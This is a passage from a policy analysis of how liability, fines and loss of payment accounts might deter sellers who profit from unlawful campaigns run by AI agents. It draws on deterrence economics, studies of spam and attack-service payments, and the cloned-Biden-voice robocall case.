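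The operator's instructions to the agents would be important evidence. WilmerHale notes that people find it easier to ask an AI system for a favorable result and approve the misleading text it produces than to order a lie. Proving dishonesty may still be difficult. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) suggests that prosecutors who cannot prove it may charge companies with more technical offenses instead.

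### The evidence against the supplement seller

The four rules require different evidence. The table assumes that the operator's agents emailed the million messages from accounts under invented names, and that the messages cited a clinical trial that never happened.

| Rule | What the seller must have known | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM, procuring an email (FTC suit) | Nothing about the false headers | A contract or messages showing that the $5,000 was for email |
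| CAN-SPAM, section 7705 | Enough that it should have discovered the emails with false headers | Complaints to the seller, and its response to them |
| LeadClick | That the clinical trial was fake | Drafts the seller saw, and its power to reject them |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | Nothing | The operator's instructions to its agents, and the seller's size |

The UK rule would be the most lenient on a small seller and among the strictest on a large one. A company that makes $50,000 from a campaign may be far below the size threshold, so it would have committed no offense. If it is large enough and sold to people in Britain, prosecutors would still have to prove the operator's fraud beyond reasonable doubt. The seller would then have to show that it had reasonable procedures, which would be hard because it never asked the operator any questions.

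The LeadClick test is the easiest to avoid, because a seller that reviews no drafts and reserves no right to reject them lacks the knowledge and, arguably, the control that the test requires. Section 7705 partly closes this gap because a seller can be liable for what it should have known. A seller paying half a cent a message might wonder how the operator could afford to check anything, but the low price alone would be weak evidence that the seller should have known, because honest email is also cheap to send.

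The main objection to a "should have known" standard is that businesses cannot tell in advance how much checking is enough. A judge may also give more weight to a large company's written policies than to a small company's actual care, as with the due-care defense in telemarketing law. New York's adware agreements did list what the advertisers had to check, but a list written for adware in 2007 would be little help with AI agents. Legislators can keep the general standard and let regulators publish examples, as the Home Office has done, although its guidance leaves the final decision to the courts.

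A seller that detects and reports emails with false headers appears to satisfy section 7705 even if all million have gone out. The UK defense instead depends on the procedures in place when the fraud occurred, which suits AI agents better because they work fast. For a marketing campaign, reasonable procedures might include reading a sample of the messages before the agents send the rest, limiting how many they can send in the first hour, and keeping the right to inspect the operator's logs.

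The burden of proof affects whether sellers keep those logs. Section 7705 makes the lack of reasonable action an element of the violation, so the FTC would presumably have to prove it, which is harder if the seller keeps no records. In Britain, a seller without records may be unable to prove its defense. WilmerHale advises companies to keep prompts, drafts and approval records for this reason, although the same records could help prosecutors prove the underlying fraud.

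## Why a penalty on the beneficiary might deter, worked through with numbers

A rule about what a seller must have known determines whether the seller has to pay a penalty. The size of the penalty and the chance of facing it mostly determine whether the threat changes the seller's behavior.

Most economic work on deterrence builds on Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 article. Becker assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

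Let G be the seller's gain from an unlawful campaign, H the harm to recipients, p the chance that the authorities catch and penalize the seller, and F the fine. A seller that cares only about its average result expects to make G − pF, so the fine deters it when

pF > G, or F > G/p.

If a court instead wants the seller to bear the full harm on average, it sets F = H/p.

The supplement seller gained $50,000 and the recipients lost $200,000. Suppose that p is 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

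| Penalty if caught | Amount | Average cost to the seller | Seller's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement of the profit | $50,000 | $2,500 | Gains $47,500 |
| Gain-based fine (G/p) | $1 million | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| Harm-based fine (H/p) | $4 million | $200,000 | Loses $150,000 |

Disgorgement only takes back the gain, so it does little to deter a seller that expects to escape 19 times in 20. A gain-based fine has to exceed $1 million to deter the seller. The harm-based fine comes to $4 a message, which happens to equal the first award against Dish. Dividing by p is one way to choose the multiplier that the appeals court wanted in that case.

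In the formulas, a 5 percent chance of paying $4 million has the same effect as a 20 percent chance of paying $1 million. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe changing the probability of punishment affects offenses more than changing its severity. If they are right, large but rare fines deter less than the table suggests.

### Fines based on gain and fines based on harm

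In theory, any fine over $1 million would be enough, so a $4 million fine needs some justification. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, offer one, which is that courts make mistakes. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act and the court estimates the gain at $950. If the fine equals the estimate, they come out $50 ahead, whether the harm was $2,000 or $200,000. If the fine is based on the harm instead, a moderate mistake rarely matters, because the harm is usually well above the gain in the cases most worth preventing.

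The supplement seller would also go ahead if a court put its profit at $45,000 and fined it $900,000. The average cost would be $45,000, which is less than its actual profit. A harm-based fine would fail to deter the seller only if the court put the harm below $50,000, a quarter of its true value.

Polinsky and Shavell also simulated a million people, each deciding whether to commit an act, with gains and harms that vary independently from $1 to $100. The best possible outcome, in which people commit only the acts whose gain exceeds the harm, is worth $16.665 million. When courts misjudge each amount by at most $1, and people know the mistakes in advance, gain-based liability loses 32 percent of that value and harm-based liability loses less than 1 percent. If courts instead misjudge harm by up to $25 and gain by at most $1, gain-based liability loses 35 percent and harm-based liability 4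 percent. Harm-based liability also does better in their model when people cannot foresee the mistakes.

Their model leaves out the chance of escaping detection, which is probably the hardest number for a court to estimate. The harm-based fine is also more likely to deter when the court gets this estimate wrong. If the court assumes p is 5 percent but it is actually 2 percent, the $1 million fine costs the seller an average of $20,000, which is too little to deter. The $4 million fine costs it an average of $80,000, and would deter at any p above 1.25 percent.

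A fine based on harm won't deter a seller who gains more than the harm. If the messages had earned the seller $300,000, it would send them and pay for the $200,000 of harm. Economists tend not to see this as a drawback, and it would be the right result by Becker's reasoning, which counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. A legislature that has banned the messages may disagree, and it could charge the larger of a fine based on harm and one based on gain. A fixed multiple of the gain is a poor substitute. Polinsky and Shavell cite the federal racketeering statute, which allows a fine of twice the gross profits. On its own, that fine would deter only people who thought they had more than an even chance of being caught.

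### The software and the operator

The formulas would work for a fine on anybody. The case for fining the client in particular has four premises:

1. Software does not fear fines.
2. Operators are cheap to replace and often judgment-proof.
3. Beneficiaries have assets and an identity that lasts.
4. Beneficiaries can influence the act.

The claim about software is the easiest to accept. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) point out that anyone who wants to steer AI agents with rewards and punishments must either understand what "motivates" them or assume that they respond to incentives as humans do. An operator could tell its agents to count each unlawful message as a $4 loss, and they might then send fewer. But the operator would need a reason to give that instruction, so the fine would still have to influence a person.

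The operator in the supplement case has $2,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why a large fine would do little to deter it. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one. Even if the operator still had its whole $5,000 fee, it could lose only $7,000, or $350 on average when p is 5 percent. In Shavell's model, people with too few assets take too little care, and none at all if their assets are low enough. They also take on risky work they would turn down if they had to pay for all the harm.

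A client can profit from an operator's inability to pay. Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), calculates that an agent's insolvency raises the joint expected profit of the agent and the principal by the unpaid part of the judgment multiplied by the probability of the judgment. If the law fined only the operator $4 million and it could pay only $2,000, then $3,998,000 would go unpaid. With a 5 percent chance of the fine, the operator and client's joint expected profit would rise by $199,900. A solvent operator would have to add about $200,000 to its price to cover the same risk, and a client hoping to make $50,000 would refuse to pay that.

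If every operator could pay its fines, it would matter much less whether the law fined operators or their clients, because operators would pass the cost on to clients. Sykes makes an exception where negotiating or enforcing contracts between the two is expensive. The deterrence argument for a beneficiary penalty is therefore strong when the operator is an individual who can't pay a large fine, and weak when it is a large advertising agency that can.

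Prison can also deter operators who have no money, but it is costly, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, add that a long sentence for a minor offense may seem unjust even if the authorities seldom catch anyone. Legislators could instead require operators to hold minimum assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may exclude some people with few assets who should be allowed to take part. A rule that operators must hold $200,000, the harm from one supplement campaign, would exclude many small operators who have never broken the law, and those who already work in secret could ignore it.

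Shavell's 1986 article also considers extending liability to people who have some relationship with the person who caused the harm. He writes that this reduces risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control what that person does. Those conditions are close to the premises about the beneficiary's assets and influence, and neither always holds.

### How much the client has to lose

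A seller can be judgment-proof too, meaning it has too little to pay the full fine. If the most it can lose is A, raising the fine above A has no further effect, and the penalty deters only when pA > G, where p is the chance of detection and G is the gain. With a 5 percent chance of detection and a $50,000 gain, the seller must have more than $1 million at stake. A seller with $600,000 in cash and stock would lose $30,000 on average, so it would go ahead even if the official fine were $4 million.

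A lasting identity gives a seller more to lose. Suppose the same seller has a known brand that will earn it another $500,000 in future profits, and a fine large enough to bankrupt it would also end the brand. It now has $1.1 million at stake and an average loss of $55,000, just enough to deter it. A seller with a month-old website that it can soon replace has no such brand to protect. If a court can look past the company to its owners, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, the owners' assets are also at stake. Otherwise the authorities have to raise p. If they raised it to 10 percent, the seller without a brand would lose an average of $60,000 and would stop.

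Larger companies can pay the fine, but it may not affect the person who hires the operator. Arlen and Kraakman note that employees have more reason to break the law for a company when their pay and promotion depend on short-run profits. A marketing manager might collect a bonus for the supplement campaign this year and work somewhere else by the time a court fines the company. Dish settled eleven years after the government sued. The fine can still have an indirect effect by leading a company to change how it pays its managers.

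### Paying for a careful operator

The client's influence over the software is more doubtful than its assets. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that control over an AI agent is spread across the model's weights, its system prompt, its tools, its safety filters and the software that runs it, none of which the user can see or change. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe developers, platforms and advertisers as "shadow principals", whose aims the agent may also serve. A client that hires an operator is usually further from these controls than a user is.

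Most of the law-and-economics writing on AI agents considers holding someone other than the beneficiary liable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers developers and deployers, and an article in Lawfare argues that existing negligence and product-liability law can deal with AI agents after some targeted adjustments. Gabison and Xian discuss the principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Users may be unable to recognize a defect in an AI agent, let alone repair it, which favors holding the provider liable, but the provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do with the agent.

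The answer under this principle depends on the failure. If a flaw in the model makes the agents ignore a correct opt-out list, the developer can probably fix it at the lowest cost. If the operator bought a stolen list of addresses, the seller could have avoided the harm by asking where the list came from. The seller can also cap the number of messages, refuse to pay for those that draw complaints, or hire somebody else.

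Suppose a careless operator's campaigns are unlawful 60 percent of the time and a careful operator's 10 percent. If a seller faces a $1 million fine and a 5 percent chance of detection, its expected fine is $30,000 (0.60 × 0.05 × $1 million) with the careless operator and $5,000 with the careful one. It would therefore pay up to $25,000 more for the careful operator, which is five times the original fee. If the only penalty were disgorgement of the $50,000 profit, it would pay up to $1,250 more.

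If the fine is $4 million, the seller pays an average of $120,000 in fines with the careless operator, which is more than the campaign earns, and $20,000 with the careful one. The seller will pay up to $30,000 extra for the careful operator and will drop the campaign if that operator charges more. If the careful operator charges $28,000 extra, the seller hires the careless one under the $1 million fine and the careful one under the $4 million fine.

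A rule that excuses sellers who took proper care, as the do-not-call defense does, can give a poor seller a stronger incentive than strict liability. Under strict liability, the seller that can lose only $600,000 loses an average of $18,000 with the careless operator and $3,000 with the careful one, so care saves it $15,000. If care excuses it completely, care saves it the full $18,000. Shavell finds the same advantage in general. But Arlen and Kraakman stress that a company excused in this way ignores the harm that remains. A campaign through the careful operator still does an average of $20,000 of harm, yet an excused seller would run it for a profit of $10,000.

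These figures are based on a seller who can tell a careful operator from a careless one. Sykes finds that holding principals liable works best when they can easily observe what their agents do, because they can then demand care and withhold payment if they don't get it. A principal who sees only the results has to reward good ones and punish bad ones, and punishment does little to deter an operator with $2,000. AI agents could be easier to observe than human telemarketers were, since software can keep a copy of every message and the seller can read a sample, provided the operator hands over complete records.

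### What indemnities change

A seller worried about fines may ask the operator for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the seller for any penalty. If the operator has only $2,000, the seller would still lose at least $998,000 after a $1 million fine, so the indemnity barely weakens the seller's incentive to be careful.

If the operator is rich enough to keep the promise, it bears the fine and has the incentive instead, and it has to charge for the risk. A careful operator would add $5,000 to its price for covering a $1 million fine and a careless one would add $30,000, the same $25,000 difference as in the earlier example. Because each operator knows its own methods, a seller that knows nothing about them could learn something from the prices. But the careless operator with $2,000 could make the same promise at an average cost of $60, so a cheap indemnity shows care only if the operator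 can afford the fine.

Judges and regulators would therefore be unwise to treat an indemnity clause as proof of a client's care. Clients also may not enforce these clauses. In 1984, Sykes cited evidence, already several decades old, that principals very rarely seek reimbursement from their agents.

Insurance raises a similar problem. In Shavell's 1986 model, people with full coverage take no care if their insurer cannot see how careful they are, but take the right amount if it can and sets their premiums accordingly. An insurer that could inspect an operator's logs might set a fair premium for the seller. Without such access, full coverage would remove the seller's financial reason to take care. Shavell also notes that American courts may refuse to enforce insurance for conduct that offends public policy, which could leave a seller that knowingly ordered unlawful messages without coverage.

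### Why a client might avoid monitoring

Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) raised the main objection to relying on large fines, and she and Kraakman illustrated it with an example in a later article. Without monitoring, a company's staff commit five wrongs and the authorities detect each with a probability of 1/5, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, the staff commit only three wrongs, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company is therefore better off not monitoring, however large the fine is.

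Monitoring raises p because it creates evidence. Arlen and Kraakman describe a securities firm that records its brokers' calls to discourage fraud, and investigators can later demand the recordings. An AI agent's logs would be at least as useful to a prosecutor, since they may contain every instruction and message.

Suppose that monitoring raises p from 5 to 20 percent for a larger seller, which hires many operators and would otherwise benefit from 100 unlawful campaigns a year. Each remaining violation is now four times as likely to bring a fine, so monitoring reduces the seller's expected fines only if violations fall by more than three quarters, to fewer than 25. If monitoring prevents 60 of the 100, recipients are much better off, but the seller expects eight fines a year instead of five.

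The problem is worse for a beneficiary than for a company whose employees steal from it, because the beneficiary loses the profit from each violation it prevents. If each unlawful campaign earns $50,000 and the fine is $4 million, the seller must prevent more than 80 of the 100 campaigns to come out ahead, even if monitoring costs nothing.

Some precautions avoid this problem. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing, which makes it more likely that the authorities will punish a wrong, from prevention, which makes the wrong harder or less rewarding without affecting detection. A seller that reviews transcripts after a campaign is policing, while one that makes the operator's software check every address against an opt-out list before sending is mostly preventing. A heavy fine gives the seller good reason to require that check. Strict liability suits prevention because the seller knows its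 own business better than a court does and can choose the cheapest methods.

A seller may need more than a filter, since a filter cannot catch a false claim that nobody anticipated. Coffee (2022) describes critics who conclude that harsh corporate penalties are counterproductive, partly because they make it expensive for a company to discover and report a crime.

### Discounts for monitoring and reporting

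The usual reply is to set lower fines for companies that monitor. Since p, the chance of detection, is higher for them, a harm-based fine should be lower anyway. At a 20 percent chance of detection, H/p is $1 million instead of $4 million. The table covers the larger seller again, assuming that monitoring prevents 60 of its 100 unlawful campaigns.

| Policy | Unlawful campaigns | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected fines per year |
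|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 5% | $4 million | $20 million |
| Monitoring, same fine | 40 | 20% | $4 million | $32 million |
| Monitoring, reduced fine | 40 | 20% | $1 million | $8 million |

With the reduced fine, monitoring saves the seller $12 million, which equals the harm it prevents. Even after giving up $3 million in profit from the missing campaigns, the seller would spend up to $9 million a year on monitoring.

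Arlen and Kraakman recommend such a system for most corporate wrongdoing. A company that fails to monitor, investigate or report pays a high penalty, and one that does all three still pays the harm divided by p. They thought the federal sentencing guidelines for companies, which since 1991 have reduced penalties for some compliance efforts, came close but did not give companies the right incentives. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, Arlen has argued in another law review article for using negotiated settlements to get companies to police themselves.

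ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from an AI policy group, describes an approach that goes further than a reduced fine, offering immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Full immunity would encourage clients to accept audits, but it would also let them ignore any harm the audits missed, as the seller does when it runs a harmful campaign for a $10,000 profit. A reduced fine would still give them a reason to prevent that harm.

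A court can discount a penalty for good monitoring only if it can recognize good monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman think this is easier when the precaution is durable technology, such as a tape recorder, than when it depends on human attention. A court could easily check whether a seller kept its operators' logs, but it would be harder to check whether anyone read them carefully. Until judges or regulators settle on a standard, sellers may monitor too little or too much.

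Reporting needs a larger discount than monitoring does, because a seller that reports a violation raises its chance of detection to 100 percent. A seller that stays silent after an unlawful campaign expects to pay 5 percent of $4 million, or $200,000, so it will report only if the fine for a reported violation is lower than that. The fine must also exceed the $50,000 profit, or the seller could run unlawful campaigns, report every one and lose nothing. Any fine between $50,000 and $200,000 would work.

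That range disappears if detection is rare enough. When p is 0.5 percent, a seller that stays silent loses an average of $20,000, so a fine low enough to make it report would let it keep at least $30,000 of its profit. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen says the probability of detection is still too low to give American companies in general a financial reason to prevent crime by their employees. Hidden clients of AI agents would probably be harder to catch than those companies, unless investigators found better ways to trace them.

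## What happened when spam sellers lost their payment services

A fine deters a hidden client only if the authorities catch the client often enough and can collect. In 2011 and 2012, companies whose brands spam sellers were counterfeiting tried a different kind of pressure by complaining to the card networks, which pushed banks to stop handling the sellers' payments. Computer scientists were already making test purchases from many of the same sellers, so they could see the complaints' effects. Their results are some of the best evidence that pressure on those who profit can reduce abuse carried out by others, although the researchers tracked the sellers' payments more closely than the abuse itself.

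### How the spam business worked

By 2010 few spammers sold anything themselves. A sponsor ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. Independent affiliates, like those in LeadClick's network, brought in customers by sending spam or manipulating search results, and the sponsor paid them a commission on each sale. The affiliate resembles an AI agent's operator and the sponsor resembles the operator's client, except that the sponsor paid by results and did not order particular campaigns.

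In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analyzed the leaked records of three sponsors that sold drugs, covering more than $185 million in sales. The records became public during a feud between the sponsors' owners. The researchers found all their earlier test orders in them, a good sign that the records were genuine. The accounts of one sponsor, RX-Promotion, show that over seven months in 2010, an average of $38 of every $100 in sales went to affiliates, $18 to drugs and shipping, $13 to payment processing and $15 to other costs, leaving $16 in profit.

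Paying affiliates by commission protected the sponsor. The sponsor paid only for advertising that worked, so it did not need to know how affiliates found customers, and it stayed away from the crimes that large spam campaigns involved, such as taking over strangers' computers. Affiliates could also switch sponsors easily, so closing one sponsor might send its spammers to a competitor.

### Three banks or thirteen?

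In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010 and identified 45 sponsors or shop brands selling drugs, replica luxury goods and software. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Banks authorized 76, and 56 went through to final payment. All but seven of those 56 orders arrived.

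Each authorized purchase revealed the acquiring bank, which collects card payments for the seller. The researchers counted 13 banks, although their list has 14 names. Three banks served the sellers behind more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. The researchers weighted each seller by how much spam promoted it and assumed that all of a seller's sites used the same bank, which was almost always true in the test purchases. The share does not measure sales, since a seller could be promoted by a lot of spam and sell little.

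Press accounts confused shares of spam with shares of purchases. Schneier on Security's *Spam as a Business* (2011) quotes a report that 13 banks handled 95 percent of the 76 orders, but those banks handled all 76. The Benton Institute's *Study Sees Way to Win Spam Fight* reports that three companies handled 95 percent of the transactions for goods the researchers bought, but that figure is a share of spam. The Journalist's Resource gives both figures correctly.

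Some sponsors claimed that they banned spam and that spammers had stolen their shop designs. The researchers tested these claims by ordering from sites that two of the sponsors promoted on their own support forums. The orders went through the same bank as orders from the spam-advertised sites, with the same numbering and the same style of confirmation email. A test purchase shows who profits from spam, but not who had it sent. If a rival sent messages linking to the supplement seller's real website, a test purchase would still lead to the seller's bank.

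The case for targeting banks was that sellers could replace almost everything else quickly and cheaply.

| What a seller might lose | Cost or delay of replacing it in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Hijacked computer that relays the shop's pages | Half a cent to 20 cents |
| Rented server whose owner ignores complaints | From $30 a month |
| Account for taking card payments | At least five days and sometimes weeks, plus setup fees |

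Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering from the major sponsors for four more months and saw only one new bank, but over a longer period the sponsors found many more. One of the three main banks, DnB Nord's Latvian subsidiary, closed nearly all the sponsors' accounts in February 2011, and they moved to banks in Georgia, Mauritius and eventually China.

### How a complaint worked

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sponsors for two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. They made 429 successful purchases, which went through 30 banks. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints that brand owners had made against the sponsors' accounts, mostly in five steps:

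1. The brand owner buys its own product from a suspicious site.
2. It sends the evidence to the card network.
3. The network traces the payment to the seller's bank and tells the bank to deal with the problem.
4. If the bank does nothing, it faces fines that rise with each further violation, and it could eventually lose the right to open accounts for sellers.
5. The bank closes the account.

The purchase cost a few tens of dollars. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

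The seller could also lose money that the bank already held. Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. RX-Promotion took in about $1.1 million a month, so over 180 days a bank would have held back around $670,000, or half of its profit over seven months. A bank can keep this money without finding the owners or winning a judgment in a foreign court, so it is a useful way to penalize sellers who could not otherwise be made to pay.

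In these complaints, brand owners didn't have to show who was responsible for the advertising, which was the hardest question in the fax cases. They complained that a site was selling fakes, not that it had broken CAN-SPAM or any other advertising law. A software company knows which shops it has licensed, so it can recognize an unauthorized seller. The supplement seller sells real supplements, so a complaint about fakes wouldn't work against it. To close its account for unlawful messages, a card network would need a rule against such advertising and some way to tell whether the seller had ordered it. Like a court, it would risk punishing a seller that someone else had framed.

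### Software sellers closed and pharmacies moved

In November 2011 a major software company began complaining about every sponsor that sold counterfeits of its products, and it pursued each new account they opened. Within weeks one sponsor, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for such software) and reported a week later that all the affiliate programs selling it had closed.

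The results of the test purchases were more mixed. McCoy and colleagues recorded what happened after each seller's account stopped being used, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

| Next purchase from the same sponsor | Software, after a complaint | Software, no complaint | Drugs, after a complaint | Drugs, no complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 2 (13%) | 18 (41%) | 3 (9%) | 49 (35%) |
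| Different bank | 8 (50%) | 18 (41%) | 25 (78%) | 66 (47%) |
| None succeeded | 6 (38%) | 8 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 26 (18%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but it is less clear from these numbers whether complaints put sellers out of business. Software sponsors were about twice as likely to stop taking payments after a complaint, but that comparison includes only 16 accounts. Drug sponsors were slightly less likely to stop, a difference small enough to be chance. Some sellers may also have refused payment because they recognized the researchers as test buyers.

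The announcements are better evidence that the software trade collapsed, because a sponsor that could still charge its affiliates' customers had little reason to turn them away. The researchers credit the company's persistence, which meant that a bank that took on a software sponsor could expect another complaint almost immediately. The complaints about drug sellers were less thorough, and the drug market was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable.

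The drug sponsor RX-Promotion survived losing some of its payment services. In May 2010, a complaint from Visa led an Icelandic bank to close the accounts RX-Promotion used for controlled drugs such as oxycodone. Those drugs brought in 48 percent of its revenue when it could take card payments for them. RX-Promotion needed 12 weeks to arrange new accounts at banks in Azerbaijan and lost money in at least one month, but by September its profit was more than 30 percent of revenue.

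### Getting around the banks

Sellers tried to stop complaints by spotting the test buyers. Fourteen drug sponsors phoned to confirm the researchers' orders, and others asked for scans of a driver's license or credit card. Some rejected every card from particular issuing banks, so the researchers had to get cards from several banks. But these checks put off real customers. After one sponsor began requiring photo identification from new customers in January 2012, an affiliate reported that only about a tenth of its orders were being completed.

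Two software sponsors dropped the complaining company's products and kept selling counterfeits of other brands. Only a brand's owner could complain about fakes of that brand, so the sponsors' banks left the accounts open. Some drug sponsors replaced Viagra with sildenafil, its generic equivalent, hoping to avoid trademark complaints.

Others disguised their payments. Sellers' banks label each card payment with a code for the type of business. In 2010, nearly 90 percent of the drug payments had a pharmacy code, but by the last two months of the study about 70 percent had a wrong one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a car-rental agency in Spain. Miscoding breaks the card networks' rules, and many banks close such accounts as soon as they find out, even without a complaint from a brand owner.

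### An attack service without PayPal

Neither spam study measured whether people received less spam. *Booted*, a later study by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, did measure abuse, using the leaked database of vDOS, a service that flooded websites with traffic to knock them offline. The database showed that vDOS earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks in two years.

In 2015, researchers posing as customers identified the PayPal accounts of vDOS and other attack services, and PayPal began closing them. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), vDOS's monthly revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 to just over $20,000. By August 2015, it was making $12,458 less a month through PayPal and only $6,360 more through Bitcoin. It also tried other companies that accept credit cards, but income from these fell from $18,167 in September 2015 to $1,700 the following June. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy,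 in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that customers who had used regulated payment methods such as PayPal were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

Attacks by vDOS fell from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. The researchers' attack data were incomplete, and some customers may have moved to other services, although PayPal was closing those services' accounts too. The decline is therefore good evidence that vDOS launched fewer attacks, but weaker evidence that attacks fell overall.

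In this case PayPal cut off the operator. The clients who had ordered the attacks were not penalized and kept their money, but many stopped buying once it became inconvenient to pay. This suggests that a service selling unlawful campaigns run by AI agents to the public may be vulnerable to losing its payment services, even if nobody identifies its clients.

### Why these results say little about fines

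Losing a payment account stops a seller's future sales until it finds another bank, but lets it keep most of what it has already earned. A fine takes money and leaves the business running. In the deterrence formulas, closing an account mainly reduces the gain from breaking the law, while a fine raises the expected cost.

The leaked accounts show that RX-Promotion paid $107,000 in fines over seven months, about 8 percent of its profit and 1.4 percent of its revenue, and kept selling. Losing card payments for controlled drugs put nearly half its usual revenue at risk. But *PharmaLeaks* attributes the sponsor's loss-making period to lost sales, large fines and higher average commissions together, so the accounts can't isolate the effect of the fines. They also can't show what a fine of several million dollars would have done.

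The evidence on telemarketing fines, such as consumers' reports to the FCC about Dish, is weaker still. A better test would compare monthly complaints about one seller before and after a penalty with those about similar sellers. National complaint totals would be less useful because they combine sellers who might fear a fine with fraudsters who expect never to pay one, and because they depend on how many people bother to complain. Even a clear drop in complaints about Dish would be hard to interpret because the long lawsuit, the penalty and the compliance reporting could each have changed the company's behavior.

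The spam studies support the claim that sellers depend on their income from buyers and that advertisers stop working for sellers who can't collect it, but they don't prove that fining beneficiaries works.

### What an AI agent's operator or client would struggle to replace

A seller that uses AI agents to find customers still has to collect payment from them. The account that takes card payments is probably as important to the supplement seller as it was to the drug sponsors. A new company with no sales history may find it especially hard to get another account after a bank has closed its first for misconduct.

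Most of the services that the agents themselves use are easier to replace. New email addresses and phone numbers are cheap, so closing an agent's accounts is more like taking down a spammer's domain. A developer can cut off an operator's access to its model, but the operator can often sign up under another name or switch to another developer. The operator can also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, on a rented computer. Nobody can then cancel the operator's access to the model, although the rental company could still shut down the computer. Cutting off model access should work best when a campaign needs abilities that only a few closed models have.

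Payment credentials, such as a card number that lets an agent spend money, are moderately hard to replace. An issuer that checks its customers' identities can refuse to give new credentials to someone it has cut off, but a client with several employees or shell companies may be able to get them in those names. Accounts that take years to build up are harder to replace. A marketplace account with thousands of good reviews is valuable partly because the seller can't quickly get another one by legitimate means.

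Cryptocurrency affects the two main payments in a campaign differently. The supplement seller could easily pay its operator $5,000 in cryptocurrency, because only two parties have to agree and both may prefer privacy. In 2010, spam sponsors similarly paid affiliates through online transfer services such as WebMoney. Stefan Savage, a co-author of both spam studies, wrote in a comment on Schneier on Security that such payments are not easy to track.

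Buyers' payments are harder to move, since thousands of ordinary people would have to change how they pay. Even vDOS, whose customers were willing to buy illegal attacks online, recovered only part of its lost income through Bitcoin. Those results date from 2015 and 2016, and paying with cryptocurrency has become easier since then. If an AI shopping agent can pay in whatever form the seller accepts, buyers won't have to learn to use cryptocurrency, and a seller that loses its card account may lose fewer customers than the software sponsors did.

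## Gains that are not sales: elections, public comments and influence campaigns

Cutting off payments works only against people who sell something. A person who uses AI agents to win an election or stop a regulation has no checkout page where investigators can make a test purchase and no seller's account for a bank to close. The messages don't have to name a product either. The gain may be a few thousand votes or a year's delay to a regulation, so a court would have no price on which to base a fine.

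### The cloned Biden voice

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a phone call in a voice like President Biden's. The caller urged them to "save your vote for the November election," falsely implying that voting in the primary would keep them from voting in November.

According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the calls in about three days. He wrote the script, and a street magician made the recording for $150 with voice-cloning software. Kramer then sent a calling company the recording, a list of voters and instructions on when to call, and the company placed 9,581 calls in one evening. No AI agent took part, but one could now do most of what Kramer did by email.

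Kramer also chose the number that appeared on the caller ID. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden and who spent that evening and the next day correcting the false message. In the fax cases, the advertisement led to a business that gained from it, but in this case a rule that penalized whoever the message pointed to would have penalized one of its victims.

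The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Because intent to defraud or cause harm was enough, the agency did not have to find that anybody gained. It started at $1,000 a call, doubled that because the conduct was so serious, and counted only the 3,000 calls it had verified. Applying the same rate to every call would have made the fine $19.2 million. Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put some of the calls onto the phone network, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

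In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that the defense called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. The defense also argued that the message never used Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. That November a federal judge entered a default judgment against Kramer in a civil suit because he had never appeared in the case. The League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, reports that the judgment covers the federal Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two state laws, and bars him from similar calls nationwide. He also owes three voters $7,500 each.

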